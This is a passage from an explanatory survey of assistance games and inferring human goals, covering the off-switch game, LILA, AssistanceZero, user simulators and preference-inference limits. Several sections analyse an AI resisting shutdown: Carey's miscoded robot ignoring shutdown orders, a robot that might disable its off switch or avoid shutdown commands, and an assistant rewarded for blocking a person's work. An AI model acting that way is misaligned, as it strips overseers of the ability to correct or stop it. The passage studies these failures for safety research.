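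Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching the robot what she values. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and each staple 0.51. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this will conclude that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each reduces the reward from her own turn by 0.02 but increases the reward from the robot's turn by 4.1.

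People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently from people who are just doing the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function than demonstrations that maximized reward. An agent that learned its model of demonstrators from bots that only do the task could misread a person who is trying to teach it.

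### When to act, wait or ask

Suppose an agent is tidying a desk and finds a stack of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 if the person wants them gone and −40 if not, and leaving them is worth 0. The agent can also ask and then do as the person says, but asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts them. The table shows the average value of each option, with the best one in bold.

| Probability that the person wants the papers gone | Throw them away | Leave them | Ask |
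|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | **0** | −0.5 |
| 50% | −15 | 0 | **4** |
| 90% | 5 | 0 | **8** |
| 99% | **9.5** | 0 | 8.9 |

Asking is best whenever the probability is between 10% and 97.5%. The range is wide because a mistake is 40 times as bad as a question. If a mistake were only twice as bad, the agent should stop asking once it was 50% sure.

Asking is also worth less if the person often answers wrongly. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the person wants the papers thrown away. If the person answers wrongly 30% of the time, the value of asking falls from 8 to 4.1, and the agent would do better to throw the papers away without asking.

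*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a similar choice in which asking carries no penalty. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait so that the person can switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. But if the robot is certain of the plan's value and the person sometimes errs, the robot does better not to wait. This is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

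In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it extremely unsure. Extra uncertainty makes the robot defer more but help less, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable its off switch, get the information there and decide for itself.

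### Assistants that learn to read a partner

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant for games like these without giving it a formula for interpreting people. Their method, LILA, trains two networks with memory together, one as the principal and one as the assistant. The two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid that holds ten objects of two kinds. When either collects an object, both earn +1 if it is the right kind and −1 if it is the wrong kind. Only the principal is told which kind is right. Each game lasts ten steps, and the assistant sees no rewards during it, so it can learn the goal only by watching the principal.

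The table shows the average joint reward on new games. In the second version, the pair lost 0.4 points each time the principal moved.

| Players | Principal moves for free | Principal's moves cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without a memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and LILA's assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that knows the right kind | 4.9 | 4.0 |

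When moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The principal gave a brief hint and then left the work to the assistant, which could also learn from the principal staying still. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) reports the same behaviour in a similar game. If the first object to appear was a bad one, the principal stayed still, and the helper concluded that the other kind was good. With the helper, the principal took about 4 actions per game instead of 29, and its reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10.

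Woodward and colleagues also found that the assistant learned to seek information. When each player could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant stayed with the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the goal, then left to collect objects by itself.

In another version, a single object lay in a small L-shaped world. The assistant already knew the goal in half of the games, and each of the principal's moves carried a 0.1-point penalty, so the principal had little reason to volunteer information. An assistant that didn't know the goal learned to step into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. This exchange works as a question and an answer, though nobody had programmed it. There were only eight possible games, and the networks had trained on all of them,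 so the result shows that asking can arise in training but doesn't show that it carries over to new situations.

Finally, ten people took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums, each with a different trained assistant. Each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone. The average score was 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, compared with 4.6 when the assistant played with the network it had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Guessing would have been wrong about half the time, so the trained assistants were learning from people's movements, but less reliably than from their training partners' movements.

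Without the games in which the assistant had the wrong fruit, the average score with people was 4.7. Woodward and colleagues conclude that once the assistants had identified the goal, they worked with people as well as with their training partners. This is plausible, but the average excludes the games in which people's goals were hardest to infer. The researchers attribute the assistants' mistakes to conventions that the two networks developed together. For example, in the game with limited vision, each pair tended to start by moving in one particular direction, which differed between pairs. People don't know such conventions, and they may stand still just to think.

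### Building a house without seeing the plan

LILA's assistant had to choose between two goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20. In the game, a simplified version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house from blocks. The goal is a house that fits inside a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both can move, place blocks and break them. They share a reward of +1 for each action that brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 for each action that takes it further away.

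Some help requires little information about the person's goal. Most houses need a foundation, so an assistant helping to build one can start digging once it sees the person mark the outline. Decorations depend on the particular plan, so the assistant has to wait until it knows more.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version built none of the house on average. Early in training, most blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it learns to do nothing. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes it hard to learn which of the assistant's actions helped. The best variant built 7.2% of the house, but its reward counted only blocks that the assistant itself placed or broke. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from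 building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A search needs to know what each move will lead to and what it will earn, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with a memory to make four predictions from everything that has happened so far: which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's actions look promising, and how much reward is still to come. The assistant chooses each action as follows:

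1. The search picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out how the world would change, and estimates the reward by averaging over the blocks that the network thinks could belong there.
4. It repeats these steps from the new situation until it reaches one it hasn't examined yet, and uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
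5. After 100 such simulations, the assistant usually takes the action that the search tried most often.

Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a location should hold a plank and a 30% chance that it should be empty. Placing a plank there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance of a plank were only 40%, placing one would lose 0.2 on average, so the assistant should do something else and watch the person a little longer.

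During training, the training program has the real plan and adjusts the network to predict it better. The program also adjusts the network's choice of actions to match the results of the search. After training, the assistant no longer needs the search. The table shows results on new houses with a person simulated by a model that the researchers trained to imitate people.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
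|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The method needs memory. In a separate, smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with memory and slightly harmed progress without it (−0.6%).

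### Choosing the person to train with

An assistant learns to interpret the actions of whichever partner it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. They had recorded 18 sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of real people building alone.

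| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to earn reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to earn reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximize reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL model's search favours actions that earn reward but also look human, and it came close to people on both measures. Assistants that had trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated people, and those that had trained with the pure reward maximizers worked worst. The researchers therefore used piKL in the remaining experiments.

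They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained similarly to language models. The first was trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the plan removed, to predict what a person would do next. Like an autocomplete tool, it builds only where it can predict the person's next action with confidence. The second was made by training the first further to imitate the experienced human helper. For this comparison, they used the piKL model as the simulated person.

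| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with a helper, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps in simulation. More recordings would probably have made the imitator more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues also present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's ratings, but they didn't compare the two. They explain that people would find it hard to judge a single action in this game, such as a step to the left.

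Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant was which. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

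Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. Once, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. It had inferred the intended height from a single action, although nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as a correction.

The study gives good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated partner can help real people with a hidden goal. But mistakes in this game do little harm, since a wrong block loses one point and takes one action to remove. The assistant can build as soon as it thinks a block is more likely right than wrong, and let the person fix the errors. It also could not ask questions. The game therefore tests how well an assistant acts on a guess, but not whether it would stop and check before doing something the person couldn't undo.

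Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. A simulated user would have a task hidden from the assistant, and at the end of the conversation a second model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to reward clarifying questions, which ratings of single replies discourage. It should also reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the user wouldn't fool a judge that knows the task. They didn't test the proposal.

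### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that can ask for help still has to recognize when it should. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this with the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level. Its mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, that chose the first agent's next action whenever it asked for help.

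The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do, and measured its uncertainty in five ways from the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. All five methods helped it reach the coin more often, but the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, because the mentor then took over early enough to steer it to the coin.

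They then tried a program that detects unusual observations. When it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, it did about as well as asking at random. To see how much better the agent could do, they also trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the mentor. One received the game's images and called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and called the mentor in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Both did much better than asking at random, but the second did so without using the coin.

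Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding that making the coin invisible hardly changed such an agent's score. The agent could be unsure whether to jump, but it was probably never unsure whether to go right, because its training had rewarded only one goal. An agent like LILA's assistant has learned from games in which the goal was uncertain, so it has a reason to track and resolve that uncertainty. But it learns to ask only about differences that mattered in training.

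### Helping without inferring the goal

Another approach is to help without inferring what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much their actions influence what happens later. The method uses records of a person and an assistant acting together to train two kinds of prediction about the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that ignores it. The assistant gets more reward when the person's action makes a bigger difference to the prediction, and none if the same things would happen whatever the person did.

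Suppose a person stands in a corridor with three locked rooms, and the assistant has the keys. An assistant that infers goals would watch for signs of which room the person wants to enter, then unlock that one. An empowering assistant would unlock all three, so the person could enter whichever they chose. The empowering assistant needs no list of possible goals, so it can help someone who wants to enter room C even if nobody considered that goal during training.

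However, the assistant may do more work than necessary, and people don't always want more options. Someone who asks for a finished report doesn't want materials for writing one, and a parent may want the medicine cabinet locked. The assistant also has to distinguish between outcomes. If its network ignored the coin in CoinRun, it couldn't tell whether the person could still reach the coin.

### Confident and wrong

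As an agent becomes more confident about what people want, it has less to learn from their actions and so less reason to defer to them. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an error in the agent's model of what people want can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In his example, a robot can carry out a plan or choose a safe alternative worth 1. The plan's value depends on θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot has the correct formula for this value in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign.

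| θ | True value of the plan | Value according to the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 |

With the faulty formula, the robot carries out the plan whatever the person recommends, because the plan looks better than the alternative for both values of θ. It also continues if the person tells it to shut down halfway through, because shutting down is worth only 0. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so the person would be better off without the robot.

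This robot considers both values of θ equally likely, but both favour going ahead, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to listen. The argument for waiting in the off-switch game requires the robot to believe that its plan might be bad. An agent can also have no reason to listen if the person's goal isn't among those it considers. In the room where an agent knew only objects A and B, nothing the person did could convince it that they wanted C.

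A meta-trained agent could fail in the same way. AssistanceZero's network gives every type of block some probability at every location, so a plan that isn't a house is never impossible. But all the goals in its training and in the human study were houses. A participant who wanted to build a bridge might have had to break a lot of blocks before the assistant stopped adding walls.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent with a good model of the person should sometimes disobey. As Carey recounts, Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that departing from a person's orders does no harm on average if the robot's belief about θ is correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an open debate about whether this kind of deference is desirable or a flaw. The two sides mostly disagree about whether designers can count on the belief being correct. Carey argues that an off switch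 is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward formula. Making the robot uncertain about everything that could matter would avoid the problem, but he considers the calculations intractable.

Milli's group also proposed having the robot follow orders for a trial period to test whether its model predicts them. If it doesn't, the robot defers to the person from then on. This would help with the person who wants C, because neither goal on the agent's list predicts their steps past A. Carey answers that the test fails if the robot's picture of the world is also wrong. For example, a robot that can't tell a good action from a similar bad one sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that it predicts them perfectly, and then performs the bad version. The CoinRun agent may have a similar flaw, because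 going to the coin and going past it could look much the same to a network that doesn't represent the coin.

Carey's alternative is a shutdown command that the robot always obeys, whatever it believes. In his example, the person can then recommend the safe option and shut the robot down if it ignores the advice, which raises the average result to 0.9. But a robot that knows about the command may avoid situations in which the person can use it. A large reward for shutting down would make the robot shut itself down even when it works properly. A reward equal to what it expects from carrying on works only if avoiding the command leaves it worse off, because it would avoid the command for even a slight gain.

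Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove or evade the module even when much of the robot's model is wrong. He thinks an assistance game could describe such a robot, but he doesn't work out how to build one.

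## From simulated partners to real people

Carey's robot misjudged people because a programmer had typed the wrong sign, but an agent can also misjudge them because it learned what behaviour means from partners that don't act like people. Most of the agents described so far trained with scripted bots, planning programs or other neural networks. These partners usually set off at once, take few pointless steps and keep the same goal until the episode ends, whereas people stop to think, press the wrong key and change their minds.

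An agent's model of the demonstrator can be accurate for its training partners but wrong for people. Woodward and colleagues explain their assistants' mistakes with human players this way.

### One recorded player

Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained their cultural-transmission agent only with a scripted bot, and they couldn't feasibly test it with live players throughout training. Instead, a team member who knew the right loop played each test task alone, and the program recorded the route and replayed it as the expert. The team also switched off collisions for the replayed player so the agent couldn't knock it off course.

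The recorded player moved differently from the bot, taking a few seconds to get oriented and varying the path from one round to the next. The player also saw the world through a camera and steered with a keyboard, while the agent has laser ranging and finer control over its speed. The agent had to find its own movements to reach the same spheres.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent's cultural transmission score (CT) with these recordings reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres and was lower with five. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing would get 0.75. If this agent followed perfectly and earned nothing alone, 0.85 means that it earned about 40% of the expert's points after the expert disappeared. If it followed less than perfectly, it must have remembered more.

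This shows that the agent can learn a route from human movement without having seen any in training. But Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that all the recordings came from one player on their own team, so they can't make statistically significant claims about people in general. They add that a navigation task leaves little room for different kinds of reasonable behaviour.

The recordings were also unusually good demonstrations, because the player knew the loop and took a nearly optimal route. Unlike the recorded player, a live demonstrator might wait for an agent that falls behind, forget which sphere comes next, or stop to look at something.

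### Cooking with strangers

Researchers have more often used a cooperative cooking game to test agents with people. Earlier agents had trained against copies of themselves and beaten human experts at games such as Go without training against people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this worked because the games were competitive.

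Two small games illustrate why an agent that assumes perfect play is safe against an opponent but not with a partner. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to make the best reply, which would leave the agent with 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns both players 8 points if the partner responds well. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

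Carroll's group built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both cooks know the goal, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. The hard part is predicting what the partner will do next. For example, a person may walk towards the dishes when it would be faster to fetch an onion. An agent that expects them to fetch the onion will also go for a dish, and nobody fills the pot.

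The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a separate model to imitate the players in each half. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. They then compared agents trained alongside copies of themselves, a population of other agents, or the first imitation model.

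The agents that trained with themselves or each other did very well together, but when paired with the stand-in, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the imitation model did much better than either, and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

With real people, the agent trained with the imitation model still scored higher in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some, but its advantage was smaller. The imitation model helped even though it predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to the agent adapting to its partner. But a planning program that relied on the imitation model sometimes did much worse than one with the correct model, because the two cooks got stuck.

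DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to do without the recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works in three steps:

1. Train several agents, each with a copy of itself and each from different random starting weights.
2. Save copies of each agent at several stages of its training.
3. Train a new agent to cook with all the saved copies.

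Agents that start with different weights develop different habits, and copies saved early in training are less skilled. Training with them teaches the new agent to work with partners of varying style and skill. In tests with people, it scored higher than agents trained with themselves, in a population, or with an imitation of human players, and people also preferred it as a partner. According to the cultural-transmission preprint, the people played the same tasks that the agent trained on.

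However, all these training partners wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained for reward cook only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might still cook only with tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled this person's plan, presumably because none of its training partners had wanted tomato soup. Partners who vary in skill teach an agent to cope with clumsy people, but it also needs partners with different goals to learn that people want different things.

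Many later studies also test their agents with a stand-in for people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to train an imitation model on held-out recordings of human play. Most researchers use a dataset of only 20 to 50 recordings. In Carroll's study, the differences between methods were smaller with real people than with the stand-in, so a high score with a stand-in probably overstates how much a method helps.

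### Simulated customers

Developers of language-model agents often replace the user with another language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

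The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most general-purpose language models made the tasks easier when they simulated people, and the agent's success rate rose as high as 77.8%. The table compares the messages people wrote with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
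| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all the details at once. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. A simulator that gives all the details upfront doesn't test whether the agent can find out what's missing. When the agent gets something wrong, people are more likely to complain, while simulators politely try something else.

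The simulators also rated agents differently than people did. Zhou and colleagues examined one simulator, GPT-5.1, in detail. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on seeming human and 0.83 points higher on whether it would use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The paper's summary describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive, which fits the ratings of the experience but not the ratings of task success.

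The benchmark's own reward didn't match people's judgements either. It checks whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and considered 33% of the marked successes to be failures or only partly successful. Neither measure is clearly right, because customers can't see the database and the expected state may not be the only good outcome.

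The participants were crowd workers, mostly English speakers in the United States, who played customers from written instructions. They had no real flight to catch and no reason to change their minds about what they wanted, so real customers could be even harder to serve than the study suggests.

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic overall. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

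### What kind of simulator to train with

A simulator that makes tests too easy can also make a poor training partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and then tested them with people. The training hides the goal, as in an assistance game:

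1. The program takes a goal from a real conversation between a person and a chatbot, such as making a text shorter.
2. The simulated user receives the goal and the assistant doesn't.
3. They exchange up to five messages each.
4. Two other language models, which also know the goal, score the conversation.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to raise the score.

One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots. The researchers kept everything else the same. In the table, the first two columns of results give the judges' scores out of 100. The last two show how often evaluators preferred the trained assistant to the original, with results from WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, followed by those from a study with people.

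| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the simulator trained on real messages | Preferred on WildBench | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. A developer who tested only with the training partner would have judged the two assistants equally successful. Testing with a different simulator revealed the difference between them without any human participants.

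Using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. The resulting assistant beat the original on WildBench 75.0% of the time. A more capable language model may write more fluently without writing more like a user. Giving the role-playing model a real opening message or a personality helped, but didn't close the gap with the simulator trained on real messages.

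The difference between the assistants was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and programming. This fits the idea that the assistant learned to deal with users from the better simulator, since the goal is usually explicit in a mathematics problem. But the evidence from people is limited to writing tasks. The 283 participants chose a topic from a list and compared two answers at each turn, so the study measured which answers they preferred, and an assistant could win by writing better prose without understanding the person's goal any better.

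Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a deliberately difficult simulator. They trained it on human conversations, including some in which users explained why they sent each message. They then rewarded it for showing 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as withholding a requirement, changing the requirements gradually, or not answering a clarifying question.

Phan and colleagues tested the trained agents with nine other simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task and did better with all nine simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, which averaged 26.1. Agents that also learned from notes based on the simulator's private reasoning averaged 31.1. These results are encouraging because Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators gave the same ranking as tests with people. But nobody in that study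 used an agent trained with MIMESIS.

Phan's group also report that an agent's success rate on τ-bench was 63.6% with people as customers and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading language models played the customer. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the figure for people matches the one Zhou's group measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan's group took it from that earlier study, part of the increase could come from using a better agent.

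### The same behaviour, different goals

Even a perfect simulator of people's behaviour wouldn't reveal the goals behind it. Suppose someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening, then turns it off each morning without getting up. They may want to get up early but give in to tiredness, or they may enjoy knowing that they can go back to sleep. A helpful robot would move the alarm across the room in the first case and leave it alone in the second. Observing the same behaviour on more mornings won't help the robot tell which case it is.

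Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) made this problem precise in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes). An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. At least four explanations fit the behaviour of the person with the alarm equally well.

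| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up at six | Gives in to tiredness |
| To do exactly what they do | Always makes the best choice |
| The opposite of everything they do | Always makes the worst choice |
| Nothing | Acts without regard to any goal |

The last three sound absurd, but they correctly predict what the person does in every situation, because anyone who knows their behaviour can construct them to match it.

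The formula with β has the same problem, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. In the room with objects A and B, a person with β = 1.39 who wants A steps towards A 80% of the time, and so does a person with β = −1.39 who wants B. Observing more steps would not help tell them apart. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, that is, that people tend to do what serves their goals.

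Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the explanation. Any complete explanation can generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra lines turn that description into any of the three absurd explanations, so each of them is within a small, fixed length of the simplest possible explanation. The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

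Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2018). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. Christiano argues that even then, nobody knows how to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The observer could use the table to copy the person, but to do better, it would need to know which of the person's actions were mistakes.

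Asking the person is a sensible next step, but it doesn't remove the problem in principle, because an answer is also behaviour, and people sometimes say what sounds good or don't know what they want. For MIMESIS's training data, users explained their messages, which gave Phan's group information that the conversations alone lacked. But anyone who uses those explanations has to assume they are mostly accurate.

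Meta-training makes such assumptions implicitly. The designers set both a scripted partner's goal and its errors, so the agent never faces the ambiguity during training. The agent could still infer people's goals correctly, but the impossibility result means that human behaviour alone can't confirm that it has.

### Learning how people make mistakes

One way around the problem is to observe people whose goals are known. The people who played customers in Zhou's study worked from written goals, and so did the people whose recorded house-building helped train AssistanceZero's simulated partner. If someone with a known goal does something that doesn't serve it, the observer can count that as a mistake. An agent could learn which mistakes people make on such tasks and then allow for them on tasks where the goal is hidden.

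Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Their demonstrators were programs that moved around small grid worlds and had built-in biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards of other tasks. In the other version, no rewards were known, so they started the network as a nearly optimal planner, then trained it and inferred the rewards at the same time.

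The second version assumes that demonstrators are close to rational, which rules out someone who always makes the worst choice. It also uses the tendency of a person's biases to stay the same from task to task while their goals change. If someone always overestimates their chance of crossing a dangerous area, that bias is easier to recognize over several tasks than in one.

Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and using one in place of an exact planner lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases. Since the demonstrators were programs, the experiments don't show how well the method would capture real people's mistakes.

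No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a model can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a person's wishes about their medicine show up in only one choice out of 1,000. A model that is wrong only about that choice would predict 99.9% of the person's behaviour correctly, but a robot that relied on it could give them the wrong medicine.

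Such cases require a very particular error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Their experiments with simulated and human data support this. Under these conditions, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred goal, so models of people are worth improving even if they never become exact.

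Designers cannot easily check whether the conditions hold for a meta-trained agent, because its model of people exists only in its weights. They can test that model indirectly by assigning goals to many people and recording how often the agent infers those goals correctly. The test should include people who hesitate, make mistakes and change their minds, and it should report rare but serious misreadings separately, because an average over all goals would hide them.

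## Whether the proxy goal is removed or moved

An agent that gets a new goal in every training episode can't store one goal in its weights, as the CoinRun agent did. But it does store a rule for choosing actions from its observations, and the training reward shapes that rule as it shaped the CoinRun agent's goal. Any rule that earns full reward on the training tasks satisfies the training objective. Sceptics conclude that meta-training moves the proxy from the goal to the rule rather than removing it.

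Suppose an agent trains in mazes with several doors. In each maze, a scripted partner wants one door open, walks to it and stops there, and the agent earns a reward for opening that door. A proxy can still get in at three places:

- The range of goals. The training partner always wants exactly one door open. The agent may be unable to infer that someone wants two doors open, just as an agent trained only on objects A and B could not infer that someone wanted C.
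- The assumed link between goal and signal. The training partner never stops anywhere else. Real people do, and the agent will open a door for someone who has stopped to tie a shoelace.
- The learned rule itself. "Open the door where the partner stops" earns exactly as much in training as "open the door that the partner wants open".

When a person stops at a door to tie a shoelace, an agent that tries to infer what people want may misread the stop and open that door. An agent that opens whichever door people stop at will open it too. If both agents then learn that the person is looking for the kitchen, which is behind another door, the first can correct its mistake, but the second will still open the door where the person stopped.

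### A stored goal or a pointer to one

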